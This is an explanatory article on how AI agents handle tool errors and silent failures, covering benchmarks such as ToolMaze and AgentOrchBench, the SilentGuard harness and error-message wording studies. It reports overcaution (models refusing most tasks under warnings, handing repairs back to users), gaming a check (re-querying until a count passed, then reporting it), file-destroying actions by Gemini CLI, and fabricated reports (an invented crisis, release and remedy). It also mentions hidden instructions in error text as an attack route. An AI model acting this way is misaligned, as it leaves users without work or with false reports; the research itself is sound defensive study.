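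Yuan and colleagues recommend catching the precise exception that the programmer expects. This would have kept the storage machines running and let the NameError escape from the eight scripts. They also built a tool, Aspirator, that searches for empty handlers and similar mistakes. It found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices in nine systems, and developers confirmed or repaired 143 of these. Aspirator skips some empty handlers, such as those followed by code that deals with the problem, and the researchers had it ignore errors during shutdown, which seldom matter.

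When a program should continue after an error, it can still report what it has lost. Wu's component could have sent its output with "not filtered: registry file missing" at the top. The notice has to be in something the user reads, since the log line about the same problem went unread for five days. A commenter on *Beware LLMs' pathological guardrailing* adds that code should never return an invalid default after an error. If a failed database query returns 0, no later step can distinguish it from a true zero. The commenter also has the model review its own changes and replace such defaults with descriptive errors, because models often find these defaults on a second pass even if they didn't follow the instruction on the first.

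Training may also encourage disclosure. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) presents a method that ranks success above an explicit fallback, and a fallback above an error. In navigation, mathematics and the game Minesweeper, models learned to fall back selectively while still performing well. In Minesweeper, they won more often and made fewer errors. The experiments did not include programming, so they don't show whether a model trained this way would write code that reports its failures.

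Even a program that stops at an error may not report it. To fix one silent failure, Wu introduced a helper function that retried failed commands and correctly passed on their exit codes. Twenty scripts that used it were set to exit at the first nonzero exit code, and they began to stop halfway through without any message. An unattended program that stops at the first error also needs a separate process to detect that it has stopped.

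### Exception chaining

Exception chaining is the basic repair for dilution. A layer of code often has good reason to replace a technical exception with one that its caller can understand. With chaining, it attaches the original exception to the new one as its cause. Python does this with the word `from`:

```python
def write_digest(notes):
    try:
        return ask_model(notes)
    except QuotaExceeded as err:
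        raise DigestFailed("evening digest not written") from err
```

The code that calls `write_digest` only has to handle `DigestFailed`, not provider or quota errors. The quota error stays attached to `DigestFailed`, and Python prints both if nothing handles the exception. Several layers can each add an exception to the chain, so an engineer can trace the missing digest back to the quota.

Even when exceptions are chained, a log or alert can omit the cause if the code builds it from `str(err)`, which normally returns only the outermost message. Chaining also doesn't help when no component raises an exception, as in the gateway race or the memory function that never ran.

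A chain of this kind exists only inside one running program, but Wu's quota error had to pass between programs as a series of HTTP replies. To preserve the cause across programs, each sender has to write it into the body of its reply, and each receiver has to read it there and copy it into its own error. Wu made this a rule for his whole system after the two failed digests. An alert that followed the rule could have read "Evening digest failed: fallback provider's free quota exhausted".

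## What does an agent do when a tool fails but reports success?

When a tool returns a wrong result with a success code, the agent receives no error. In most tests of these silent failures, agents usually accept the result as fact and continue.

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) tested language models with a faulty calculator that returned wrong answers without an error signal. The models often accepted these answers, although Kraishan notes that a short disclaimer in the prompt improved detection. A model can partly check a calculator with its own arithmetic, but it has no independent estimate of how many records a database holds.

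Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, compared announced failures with silent ones. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 multi-step tasks, such as finding a share price and converting it to euros, and 270 simulated tools that can fail at chosen steps. Its explicit failures, such as an HTTP 404 error, and implicit ones, such as a negative stock count, correspond to the loud and quiet faults in Kraishan's experiment. Brief failures affect only the first call to a tool, and permanent ones affect every call. With a prompt that warned of tool failures, nine models recovered at these average rates:

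| | Explicit failure | Implicit failure |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | 81.4% | 27.7% |
| Permanent | 38.1% | 17.6% |

To recover, an agent had to retry after a brief failure and find another route around a permanent one, or stop if there was none. Retrying clears a brief failure whether or not the first call returned an error, so the 54-percentage-point gap in the top row probably arises because agents don't realize they should retry. The gap is smaller for permanent failures partly because agents handled those badly even with an error message.

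Agents did much worse without the warning in the prompt. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when the tools worked and about 6% when one failed briefly and silently. The warning raised its completion rate under such failures to 28%. Larger models were not much better at recovering. Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in ordinary task success but only 4.9 points in recovery, though six models is a small sample for identifying a trend.

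A bad value can also spread to later steps. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of long tasks with many tools, agents reused the invalid value in 42.2% of cases after an implicit failure, but they never used the text of an error message as input to a later tool call.

### Silent failures in public databases

The faults in these tests were artificial, but Dip and colleagues found similar ones in real services. They probed 15 public research APIs, which let programs query a database over the web. They sent each API a query with no filter, one with the documented filter, and two or three with plausible but wrong names for that filter. For example, a search for human genes at NCBI, a US government biology database, needs the term `human[orgn]` in the search text. A plausible mistake is to send a separate parameter, `organism=human`.

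Ten of the 15 APIs ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count with HTTP 200 and no warning. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, returned 2,921,148 instead of 4,225, which is 691 times the correct count. A careful reader might question that number, but would be much less likely to question the 18,185 that iNaturalist, which collects wildlife sightings, returned instead of 11,212.

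Some APIs failed silently in other ways. Of the 14 that the researchers could test for page limits, six returned fewer records than requested and gave no error. Three APIs ignored a valid filter if its value contained a typo. In total, 11 of the 15 APIs responded to at least one plausible mistake with a success code and a wrong result. The researchers made these mistakes on purpose, so the probes don't measure how often agents make them in ordinary work.

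Such a failure is hard to blame on a single component, because the API may ignore unknown parameters by design and the agent may have copied the wrong name from faulty documentation. Singh and colleagues therefore treat silent failure as a property of the whole chain, from the agent through the code that wraps the API to the tool itself. API builders can still keep the failure from being silent by rejecting unknown parameters, as five of the 15 services did.

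### The count identity

Nothing in the number 18,185 shows that it is wrong. SilentGuard, the system that Dip and colleagues built into an agent's harness, looks for contradictions by sending extra queries to the same API. For filtered counts, it relies on a simple identity. If *N* is the number of records that match a query, then for any conditions *A* and *B*:

*N*(*A* and *B*) + *N*(*A* and not *B*) = *N*(*A*)

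Take a catalog of 400 records, of which 120 are human. Thirty of the human records come from liver and 50 from lung. An agent asks how many are human and from liver, and the harness then sends the other two queries. The table shows the replies from a working API and from two broken ones:

| Query | Working API | API that ignores the tissue filter | API that reads "liver" as "lung" |
|---|---|---|---|
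| Human and liver | 30 | 120 | 50 |
| Human and not liver | 90 | 120 | 70 |
| Sum of these two | 120 | 240 | 120 |
| Human | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Result of the check | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The check catches the ignored filter because 240 does not equal 120. It misses the misread filter because the API misapplies it the same way in both queries, so the wrong result of 50 is consistent with the other results. A more realistic case is an API that matches prefixes, so a search for "liver" also counts records labeled "liver tumor". Detecting an API that is consistently wrong requires an independent source of data.

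The identity can also fail when the reported count is correct. If an API ignores the word "not", it returns 30 for both queries, and the harness rejects a correct answer because the counts sum to 60. Missing data can have the same effect, since a human record with no tissue listed may match neither "liver" nor "not liver". The identity held on all 25 live queries the researchers tried, but they acknowledge this is a small sample.

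SilentGuard repeats the test for each condition in the request, which takes two extra queries per condition. One simpler check changes a filter's value and tests whether the count changes. It caught 26 of the 28 ignored filter names in the probes. Another compares each parameter name with the API's published list and blocks the request if a name is not on it.

### Warnings, permission and enforcement

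Dip and colleagues built a benchmark called AgentOrchBench to test what agents do with this evidence. Seven open-weight models answered 36 questions about a catalog of 400 synthetic records, such as how many records came from tumors and had passed quality control. The catalog returned only a count, so the agents could not inspect individual records.

The researchers injected six kinds of fault, one at a time. The catalog dropped the last filter, ignored any filter on a certain field, replaced "and" with "or", ignored "not", reported at most five matches, or added one to the count. Every faulty reply had HTTP 200, and asking again produced the same number. The agents' answers varied with what the harness did after a failed check:

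| Harness action | Wrong | Correct | No count given | Correct without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Adds a warning | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Adds a warning, and the prompt permits "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| Withholds the count (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

Some answers were correct despite a fault because the fault did not always change the count. For example, an API that ignores "not" still returns the correct count for a question without a "not".

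When a result fails the check, SilentGuard first repeats the request. If the new result also fails, the harness removes the count from the reply and tells the agent not to guess. The agent can try a different query, but the harness accepts only a count that has passed the check. After rejecting two unverified answers, it reports that the count cannot be determined.

The warning alone did little to stop the agents from reporting the suspect count, even though their answers often reflected it. In a test with an earlier version of the warning, the agents' average stated confidence was 0.43, compared with 1.00 on runs without a fault, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. They still reported the count in 64.4% of the runs with a warning. Agents also ignored most flags from a second model, which acted as a judge and was given the results of the extra queries. The judge flagged 82.4%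 of the faulty runs, but the agent reported the count anyway in 77.4% of the runs it flagged.

Dip and colleagues conclude that agents give a number by default. They cite research that attributes guessing to training and scoring that reward a guess over an admission of ignorance. The wording of the tasks may also have contributed, since each one asked for an answer in the form `count=<n>`. The same kind of warning worked much better once the prompt allowed another answer, which supports their explanation.

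But permission to withhold an answer was not enough without evidence. When the prompt warned of unreliable APIs and allowed "cannot be determined", but came with no check, 73.3% of answers were wrong. With a judge that could block results but did not see the extra queries, 70.8% were wrong. Even with both evidence and permission, between 0% and 59% of answers were wrong, depending on the model. With SilentGuard, no open model got more than 4% wrong.

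Removing the number, as SilentGuard did, also mattered. In another version, the harness accepted only verified counts but left the rejected one visible, and 8.8% of answers were wrong. In about half of those cases, the agent kept sending new queries until one passed the check, then reported its count even though that query did not answer the original question.

### Frontier models and real APIs

Three commercial models from OpenAI were no safer without a guard. Their shares of wrong answers under the same faults were:

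| Model | No check | Warning | Warning and permission | Count withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

Sol had the most wrong answers without a guard, but it responded well to a warning. The warning also made these models too cautious, and their average accuracy on tasks without a fault fell from 92.1% to 71.8%. When the researchers told the models to run the consistency check themselves, only 4.5% of answers under a fault were wrong, but accuracy on tasks without a fault dropped to 20.4%, probably because the models refused most tasks. With SilentGuard, accuracy on tasks without a fault was 98.1%. Genentech, the biotechnology company where two of the researchers work, ran these tests on an internal platform and does not release the logs, so outsiders cannot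 recount the answers.

The team also tested agents on nine real APIs after changing one filter name in the documentation. The seven open models gave a wrong count in 89.8% of runs without a guard and 21.3% with SilentGuard. Their correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%, a recovery that did not occur on AgentOrchBench. For the three OpenAI models, wrong counts fell from 57.8% to 8.9%.

The check against the published parameter list did as well on its own (21.0% wrong), so the count identity did not contribute to this improvement. The check worked because it turned a silent failure into an explicit one. The agent received an error listing valid parameters and could rewrite its query. A badly worded error, however, can mislead an agent.

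The remaining wrong answers came mostly from services such as NCBI, where filters go inside the search text and don't appear in the parameter list. The parameter check also fails when a parameter has the right name but the wrong value. In one test, the documentation for iNaturalist gave a date format that the service silently ignores. Without a guard, 97.1% of answers were wrong, and with the parameter check alone, 100% were wrong. The full system reduced wrong answers to 20.0% by comparing counts for different dates, but only 2.9% of answers were correct because the agents seldom found the right format.

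### The costs of withholding

On AgentOrchBench, SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by giving no answer. The tradeoff depends on how often tools fail. If a quarter of runs have a fault, Dip and colleagues estimate that an agent without a guard would answer 90% of the questions and get 24.6% of those wrong. With SilentGuard, it would answer 67% and get 3.3% of those wrong. Out of 100 questions, the user would get about 20 fewer wrong answers and three or four fewer correct ones. That is a good trade if somebody will act on the answer, but it may leave a user who has no other source without an answer.

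The trade-off is worse for unfamiliar faults. After finalizing the design, the team wrote six new kinds of fault and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, but correct answers also fell by about half, from 38.9% to 19.0%.

The team also tried automatic repair, in which the harness recounts the records by another route. This produced correct answers 57.3% of the time on the original faults. On the new faults, it returned 102 wrong counts in 216 tasks and marked 49 of them as verified, so a user could not have told those 49 from real corrections.

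The extra queries also take time. With SilentGuard, a run with a fault took 18.9 seconds on average, compared with 9.2 without it, and used almost three times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for). Stopping the check at the first failure would reduce the extra queries on faulty results from 5.2 to 2.3 without missing any more faults.

Some operations also don't allow exact checks. Dip and colleagues examined the documentation of 13 public APIs and found that exact checks are possible for all 43 operations that search for or list records, but for only five of the 16 that look up a single record by its identifier.

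Blind retry, which sends every call twice and keeps the second reply, works better than SilentGuard on brief faults because it can clear them without detecting them. In ToolMaze tasks where a tool failed silently once, agents completed 60.4% with blind retry and 47.6% with SilentGuard, contrary to the team's prediction. Blind retry does nothing for persistent faults, and left 89.5% of answers wrong on the real APIs. It is also dangerous with tools that act on the world, because it repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per ToolMaze run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard.

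### Suggesting another tool

ToolMaze offers no exact identities, so SilentGuard learns its rules there from examples. The method comes from Panthi and Abdelfattah's *Outcome Monitors* (2026). Their software searches records of runs in which the tools worked for patterns that always hold. For instance, a price may always be positive, or the customer number in a reply may always match the one in the request. When a later result breaks a rule, the software leaves the result in place and adds a note that names the broken rule and lists other tools the agent could try.

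On ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, the notes raised the completion rate of four models from 10.9% to 28.1%. Almost all of the benefit came from the list of tools, since a note without it did no better than no note. Extra detail about the fault made no detectable difference. On AgentOrchBench, Dip and colleagues similarly found that 70.1% of answers were wrong after a warning alone, and 37.2% when the warning also named recovery tools. Agents seem more likely to act on a warning if it gives them something else to do. On AgentOrchBench, acting on it mostly meant answering "cannot be determined" more often, because the catalog could seldom supply the right count.

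Learned rules detect only violations of patterns in the examples. To such rules, a count of 120 looks as normal as a count of 30. Outcome Monitors flagged only 3.5% of the faulty runs on AgentOrchBench, leaving 72.2% of answers wrong. Panthi and Abdelfattah also tested their software on faults modeled on Wu's incidents. Its detection rate fell to 46% for faults outside its rules, and agents completed no more tasks than before.

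A learned rule can also be wrong, because a pattern may hold in every example by chance. SilentGuard estimates the probability of a false alarm as 1/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of examples that fit the rule, and withholds a result only if this is 1% or less, which requires at least 98 examples. No rule in the ToolMaze runs had more than 52, so the harness only issued warnings there.

### The Gemini CLI file loss

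In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta was trying out Google's Gemini CLI. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, a command to create a directory failed, but the agent continued as though the directory existed. It then tried to move Gupta's files there one by one, and the moves overwrote all but one of them.

This result fits the way a move command can behave when its destination does not exist. The computer treats the destination as a new name for each file, so each file replaces the one before it and only the last remains.

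Gupta described the incident in a post titled "I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files". The post has since been deleted, according to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers are still wary of AI coding assistants*, but readers quoted parts of it in a Hacker News thread shown on the site frontpage. In one quoted passage, the agent told Gupta that the command to create the folder "likely failed silently" and that it had misinterpreted the later moves as successful.

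The word "likely" matters because the agent was inferring the cause after the files had disappeared. Gupta also warned that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had written his technical analysis with AI's help. The command may have returned an error that the model overlooked, or the harness may have failed to pass the error on. One commenter in the discussion had seen other coding tools lose track of whether a terminal command had failed.

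In either case, the agent could have found the problem by listing the contents of the new directory before moving anything into it. Dip and colleagues suggest that a harness could run this kind of check by reading back what a tool has written, but they did not test it. When moving files, the harness would also have to block the first move until the check had passed, since a check after the last move would have come too late for Gupta.

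## What happens when an error message misleads the agent?

Agents recover from explicit errors far more often than from silent ones, but recovery also depends on how the error is worded and where it appears in the context. Programmers write most error messages for other programmers, who can open a terminal, edit a settings file or come back in a minute. An agent that can do none of those things may give up on a problem it could have solved another way.

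### Instructions for a different reader

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents connect to servers that offer tools. Many MCP servers are thin wrappers around older web APIs, and their error messages still address human developers. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, collected 3,001 error messages from the source code of 150 popular MCP servers. (This is Wenjing Wu, not the Wu who built the personal assistant.)

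Nearly every error message gave the cause of the failure, and 949 also included a next step. About half of those steps (477) were correct only under conditions that the server cannot check, such as whether the caller has a terminal. The server can't check for a terminal because a coding agent that has one sends the same request as a chat app that can only call tools.

The mismatch was worst for login errors. Of the 67 steps in those messages, 62 called for a terminal command, a settings change or a visit to a web page. For rate limits, which cap how often a client may call a service, 20 of the 30 steps were to wait and retry, and none identified the call to repeat. OpenAI's Codex agents did the labeling using a written codebook, so the exact counts depend on their judgment.

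### Replaying the same failure with different words

Xu and Wu measured the effect of an error message's wording using tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated services. They replayed a task's correct calls up to a chosen point, made the next call fail and saved the state. A model then received one of six error texts and continued from that state. They counted the model as having recovered if, at the end of its turn, every service was in the state the correct calls would have produced.

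The 168 scenarios covered seven types of failure, with 24 scenarios for each. Five OpenAI models ran each scenario three times with each text, for a total of 15,120 runs. The models could call the task's tools but had no terminal, browser or clock.

In the expired-login scenarios, the agent had logged in earlier in the conversation, but the session was gone. It could recover by calling the login tool with the same credentials and repeating the failed call. One text gave only the cause, for example "create_ticket rejected the call: no authenticated session exists." Another added a terminal command, "Please run: reddit-mcp-buddy --auth", and a third added "Call ticket_login first." The recovery rates were:

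| Model | Cause alone | Cause and terminal command | Cause and login tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 58% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 57% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85% | 46% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 6% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83% | 57% | 88% |
| Mean | 82% | 45% | 84% |

An error message that stated only the cause was usually enough for the agent to make the repair, and naming the login tool helped little more. The extra sentence containing the command caused the failures. With that sentence, GPT-6 Astra, the largest model of the newest generation in the test, failed to make the repair in 68 of 72 runs. In 48 of those runs, its final message left the repair to the user, although the login tool was available to it.

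Xu and Wu call this literal compliance, meaning that the agent treats the written step as the only repair and stops if it cannot carry out that step. They cite OpenAI's guidance, which describes GPT-6 Astra as more inclined than earlier models to take written boundaries seriously and hand work back. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it. The evidence also comes from only five models, all made by one company, and the command lowered the score of Luna, the smallest GPT-6 model, by only 26 points, compared with 69 for Astra.

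Stopping to ask for help is sometimes the right response. Of the 62 surveyed login messages that named a step the agent could not take, only 12 came from a server with a tool that could make the repair. In the other 50, an agent limited to the server's tools would have needed a person. Asking for help is also better than inventing a result, but a request sent overnight may go unread for hours, and the work stops in the meantime.

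### When the wording matters

The other failure types show when an agent depends on the error message. The table gives average recovery rates for four of the six texts. The "impossible step" is one the agent's tools can't perform. In the last three rows, the correct step includes the name of the tool to call.

| Failure | "Operation failed." | Cause alone | Cause and correct step | Cause and impossible step |
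|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit or format | 83% | 79% | 82% | 81% |
| Missing required field | 86% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Wrong tool | 80% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Missing resource | 98% | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| Expired login | 61% | 82% | 84% | 45% |
| Missing permission | 0% | 0% | 53% | 0% |
| Rate limit | 59% | 5% | 88% | 8% |

In the first four rows, the mistake is in the agent's own call, which is still in its context. An agent that sent "40 gallons" to a tool that expects a number can find the mistake by rereading the call, regardless of the error message. Expired sessions, missing permissions and rate limits are not visible in the call, so the agent has to rely on the message.

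In the rate-limit row, agents recovered in 59% of runs after "Operation failed." but in only 5% when told the cause. Agents that weren't told the cause had no reason to stop and often repeated the call, which always succeeded immediately in this experiment. Those told about the rate limit usually ended the turn, a reasonable response for a program that has no clock. Adding "Wait before retrying.", a sentence from GitHub's server, raised recovery only to 6%, while sentences such as "Wait a few seconds and call place_order again" raised it to 88%.

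Both high figures would probably be lower with a live service, because a real rate limit lasts for some time and an agent that retries immediately may get the same error again. The result is stronger evidence that agents need an explicit instruction to retry than that vague error messages work better than honest ones.

A server's developer can fix the problem by writing the next step as a call to one of the server's own tools, which every caller can make. Someone who builds an agent on other people's servers can't change the error messages but can filter them. Xu and Wu used GPT-6 Luna to delete every sentence containing a next step before the agent read the error. When the original message gave a terminal command as the next step, this filtering raised recovery from expired logins from 45% to 82%, the same rate as when the message gave only the cause.

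The filter costs $0.09 to run on all 949 surveyed messages with a step. It is less precise on real messages than in the experiment. Of the 764 messages with a separable step, it removed the step from 752 but left the rest of the message unchanged in only 548. It would also do harm on permission errors and rate limits, where the deleted sentence may contain the only repair the agent would have tried.

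### The same words in a different place

Each message in a model's context is labeled as coming from the user, the model itself or a tool. A tool's error normally arrives in a tool message, often after thousands of words of other output. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested whether agents respond differently when the same information appears elsewhere.

They sorted errors by how the agent should respond and wrote one fixed sentence of guidance for each of three kinds. The guidance for a temporary fault was that repeating the same call should succeed. For a mistake the agent could fix, the guidance was to correct the value identified in the error. For an error the agent could not fix, such as a denied permission, it was to tell the user what had happened. Ambiguous errors, such as a missing file, got no guidance because the right response depends on the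 task.

The main comparison had five conditions:

| Condition | Failed call and its error | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Kept | None |
| C1 | Kept | At the end of the tool message |
| C2 | Removed | In a note at the end of the last user message |
| C3 | Kept | In a note in a new user message after the failure |
| C4 | Removed | In a note in a new user message |

The note was identical in the last three conditions. It described the failed call and its error, then gave the guidance. The experiments covered 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, most of them much weaker than the OpenAI models that Xu and Wu tested.

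Five of the six models in the first study retried a temporarily failed call in at most 37% of cases when the error was left in the tool message without guidance. One of the five, Qwen3-8B, never retried. Adding guidance to the tool message raised its retry rate to only 8%, but moving both the error and the guidance to the user's message raised it to 100%.

For these weaker models, the wording of the error message also mattered when the mistake was in the agent's own call. Qwen3-8B corrected a fixable mistake in 2% of cases without guidance and in every case when the tool message included one sentence of guidance. The finding that wording hardly affects whether agents correct such mistakes may therefore hold only for stronger models.

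Removing the failed exchange (C2) made Meta's Llama models much less likely to stop after errors they could not fix. Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly after 95% of these errors when it saw the original conversation, but after only 2% under C2, where it kept calling tools instead. Under C3, it stopped correctly every time. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, even adding "Do not call any tool again." under C2 did not help, but a new user message after the failure restored stopping in 59 of 60 cases.

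C3 and C2 performed about equally on synthetic errors, except with the Llama models. Woo and colleagues also injected errors at 30 places in six real coding sessions. With C3, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B chose the correct next action in 55.6% of cases and Qwen3.6-27B in 57.8%, both 34.4 percentage points higher than with the untouched conversation. C3 was clearly better than C2 only for Qwen3.6-27B, and six sessions are too few to settle whether keeping the failed exchange generally helps.

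### From the next action to the finished task

Woo and colleagues then built C3 into an inference engine, the software that runs a model, and had it detect and classify errors from their text. On ToolMaze, the benchmark of multi-step tasks with failing tools, this raised the pass rate on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for two larger ones. Most of the smaller models' gain came from brief faults, where their pass rate rose from 2.7% to 28.3%. For permanent faults, an agent passed if it stopped calling tools, even if it did not complete the task.

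The engine attached the right guidance to 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, the wrong guidance to 3.9%, and none to the rest. When the researchers supplied the exact kind of every fault, the pass rate was another 17 to 19 points higher, even though they put this guidance in the tool message, where it was less effective. A tool's developer usually knows whether a failure is temporary, so if the error included this, other software wouldn't have to infer it.

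The engine produced no measurable gain on the second benchmark, Kraishan's 24 tasks, which mix visible failures with silently corrupted results. On the visible failures, agreement with the correct final state went from 80.2% to 79.1% for the smaller models and from 77.4% to 77.9% for the larger ones. Woo and colleagues suggest that correcting one step may not change the final state of a long task. One of the three visible faults, a missing tool, also counted as ambiguous and got no guidance. Silent corruption produced no error for the engine to detect.

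A small test with the coding agent Qwen Code suggests that delivery can also affect honesty. The agent had to fetch data from a service that always refused access, so any result file it wrote was invented. Without the note, Qwen3-8B wrote one in 33% of runs and Qwen3-32B in 50%. With the note, neither model did, and all 12 runs ended with a report of the access problem. The test had only six tasks per model, but the result is important because the error was explicit both with and without the note.

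The method has two risks. Telling the agent to repeat a call can duplicate a payment, just as blind retry can, so Woo and colleagues would limit this guidance to calls that are safe to repeat. Moving text from a tool into a user message also gives that text more authority, which an attacker could exploit by hiding instructions in an error.

### A raw Python error and a loop

Two bug reports collected by Chen and colleagues show less helpful messages in real agents. In CrewAI issue 668, the model used a tool for asking another agent a question but omitted the required argument `coworker`. The harness filled the gap with `None`, Python's value for "nothing", and ran the tool anyway. The tool then tried to check how the coworker's name began, and the user received this:

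`'NoneType' object has no attribute 'startswith'`

The message accurately describes the line that failed, but it omits the name of the missing argument and the fact that the caller left it out. Workarounds that users shared in the discussion helped only some people.

Checking the arguments before running the tool preserves information about what was wrong with the call. In *L5_tasks_event_planning*, a forum post about a CrewAI agent, the model sent a search tool an argument called `string` instead of `search_query`. The resulting error included "missing 1 required positional argument: 'search_query'", which is enough to correct the call. Chen and colleagues examined accepted fixes for unexpected arguments, and many of them add such a check. One fix makes Gemini-CLI reject a request to read a file if the path is undefined.

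A specific error message can still be wrong. *Hierarchical Process*, a post on CrewAI's forum, describes a manager agent that could not delegate work to a report writer. The error message listed only the manager's own role as a coworker it could choose.

Gemini-CLI issue 5629 concerns a text replacement tool that requires the model to supply the old text exactly as it appears in the file. When the model got the text slightly wrong, the tool returned "Failed to edit, 0 occurrences found for old_string". The agent repeatedly reread the file, made the same kind of mistake and got the same error, until it reached its step limit or the user closed the session. The failed calls also accumulated in the context, which can affect later work.

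Reece (2025) saw the free version of Gemini CLI get stuck in a similar loop while editing a website's style files. The agent eventually proposed reading the whole file, removing the unwanted block and writing the file back. The error message in issue 5629 is accurate, but it doesn't suggest this approach or show where the two texts differ. Showing the closest matching passage from the file would probably have been more useful than reporting zero matches again.

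### Handlers that return errors to the model

An agent can react to an error only if the harness puts it into the context. The Model Context Protocol separates protocol errors, which concern the exchange between the agent's software and the server, from tool execution errors. *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a proposal accepted into the standard, reclassifies invalid arguments as tool execution errors so that the model can receive the error and correct its call.

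Exceptions inside a tool need a handler. LangChain's *ToolErrorMiddleware* lets a developer choose which ones the model sees:

```python
def on_error(exc, request):
    if isinstance(exc, SessionExpired):
        name = request.tool_call["name"]
        return f"Session expired. Call ticket_login, then {name} again."
    return None  # any other exception stops the run
```

If the function returns text, the model receives it as an error message and continues, but if it returns nothing, the exception ends the run. This lets an agent recover from an expired login without hiding a bug in the tool.

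LangChain recommends giving the model an exception's type rather than its raw text, which may contain passwords or internal details. But the type alone can be too vague. In the CrewAI case, "AttributeError" would have been no more useful than the original message, so the developer still has to write a safe explanation of the cause.

Some errors don't need to go to the model right away. The harness can handle a rate limit more easily than the model can, because the harness has a clock and a record of which call failed. LangChain offers a separate retry handler that by default waits about one second before the first retry and two before the second, then passes the error to the model if both retries fail. Those waits are too short for a limit that resets every minute, so the developer may need to lengthen them.

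Other defaults affect whether a person learns of the problem. LangChain can cap the number of model calls to stop a loop, but it ends the run at the limit without raising an exception unless the developer chooses that option. Model providers return refusals as successful responses, so a run in which the model refuses the task ends as if it had succeeded unless the developer uses LangChain's refusal handler.

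Several other agent frameworks have handlers for tool errors. In October 2026, Woo and colleagues found no controlled evaluation of any of them, so there is little evidence on which defaults work best.

### One error, three readers

A single message cannot serve the model, the log and the person equally well. For the failed ticket, the three versions could look like this:

| Reader | Useful content |
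|---|---|
| Model | "create_ticket failed because the session expired. Call ticket_login, then call create_ticket again." |
| Log | The original exception and its causes, the status code, the arguments without passwords, the time, the run's identifier and every retry |
| Person | "The ticket for order 512 has not been created. The agent could not log in again. Please reconnect the ticket service in Settings." |

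The experiments most directly support the version of the error message written for the model. That version needs to include the cause, whether repeating the call can help, and a next step the agent can take with its own tools. If no such step exists, the message should direct the agent to report the problem and leave the task unfinished.

The log should keep the technical detail that the other two readers don't need, because an engineer may have to find out why the session expired. A shortened message would lose the cause, just as the layers of code did with the failed digest.

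The person needs to know what remains undone and what they can do about it, including any terminal command or web page that only they can use. They do not need an alert for every failed call. Google Cloud's developer documentation warns that tool errors are often a normal part of an agent's work and may mislead users who see them without context. An expired session that the agent repairs in two calls can stay in the log, but if the agent cannot repair the session, it should tell someone while there is still time to create the ticket by hand.

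## How does an agent turn an error into a plausible report?

A language model writes fluent text about whatever is in its context. If an error message gets there looking like ordinary data, the model may report it as though it were news. Wu documented four cases of this fail-plausible output in eight weeks of running the personal assistant. An agent can also give a false report when no error has reached it, because it claims work it never did or has lost the record of work it did.

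### The "platform crisis"

One of the assistant's nightly jobs looks for connections across about 290 notes. A model first extracts notable points, or "signals", from the notes in batches, and the job saves them in a cache. A second model call then looks for patterns in the cache. One night the job went wrong in seven steps:

1. Some text scraped from the web contained a malformed character, half of a two-part Unicode code that is invalid on its own.
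2. Python raised an exception at that character while writing a request to the model, which left the request cut off partway.
3. The adapter that handles requests to model providers rejected the truncated request with HTTP 400.
4. The job logged the error, but its logging function wrote to the same output stream as the signals.
5. The calling script captured everything in that stream and saved it, so the cache filled with lines reading "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
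6. The second model call, which asked for patterns across subjects, produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models, and the crisis did not exist.
7. The assistant sent the analysis to its owner as a routine digest.

Wu's explanation for the sixth step is that trouble at a platform was the most probable story to fit a collection of error codes.

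A command-line program has two output streams: standard output for results and standard error for messages about the run. The shell expression `$(...)` captures only standard output. In outline, the repair looks like this:

```bash
log() { echo "$1"; }       # before: the message joins the results
log() { echo "$1" >&2; }   # after: the message goes to standard error

signals=$(extract_signals "$notes")
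```

With `>&2` in place, the request still fails, but the error text no longer enters `signals`, so the second model call never receives it. Wu also made the job clean up malformed characters, but considers the redirection the more important fix. Scraped text will always contain new defects, whereas mixing error messages with normal output was a single flaw in the assistant's code.

Even with the redirection, the job can still fail silently. Unless the script also checks for missing signals, the owner gets a digest that leaves out some notes without warning, though this is less harmful than an invented crisis.

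### The invented remedy, success and release

In another incident, the assistant saved a system alert in the chat history as one of its own messages. When the owner asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model said it had received a follow-up task about the alert and told the owner to give the computer's job scheduler access to the whole disk. A similar permission later turned out to matter for a different fault, but at the time the model had no evidence that the scheduler needed it.

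In one case, the model call for a weekly review failed, and a fallback script sent leftover headings instead. The script also recorded in a status file that a model had written the review.

The invented release appeared in an evening digest. The prompt listed the day's papers most relevant to the owner's project but didn't explain why they were included. The model inferred that the project had shipped. It then announced the public release of a version number that existed only in the project's changelog and added an invented source label.

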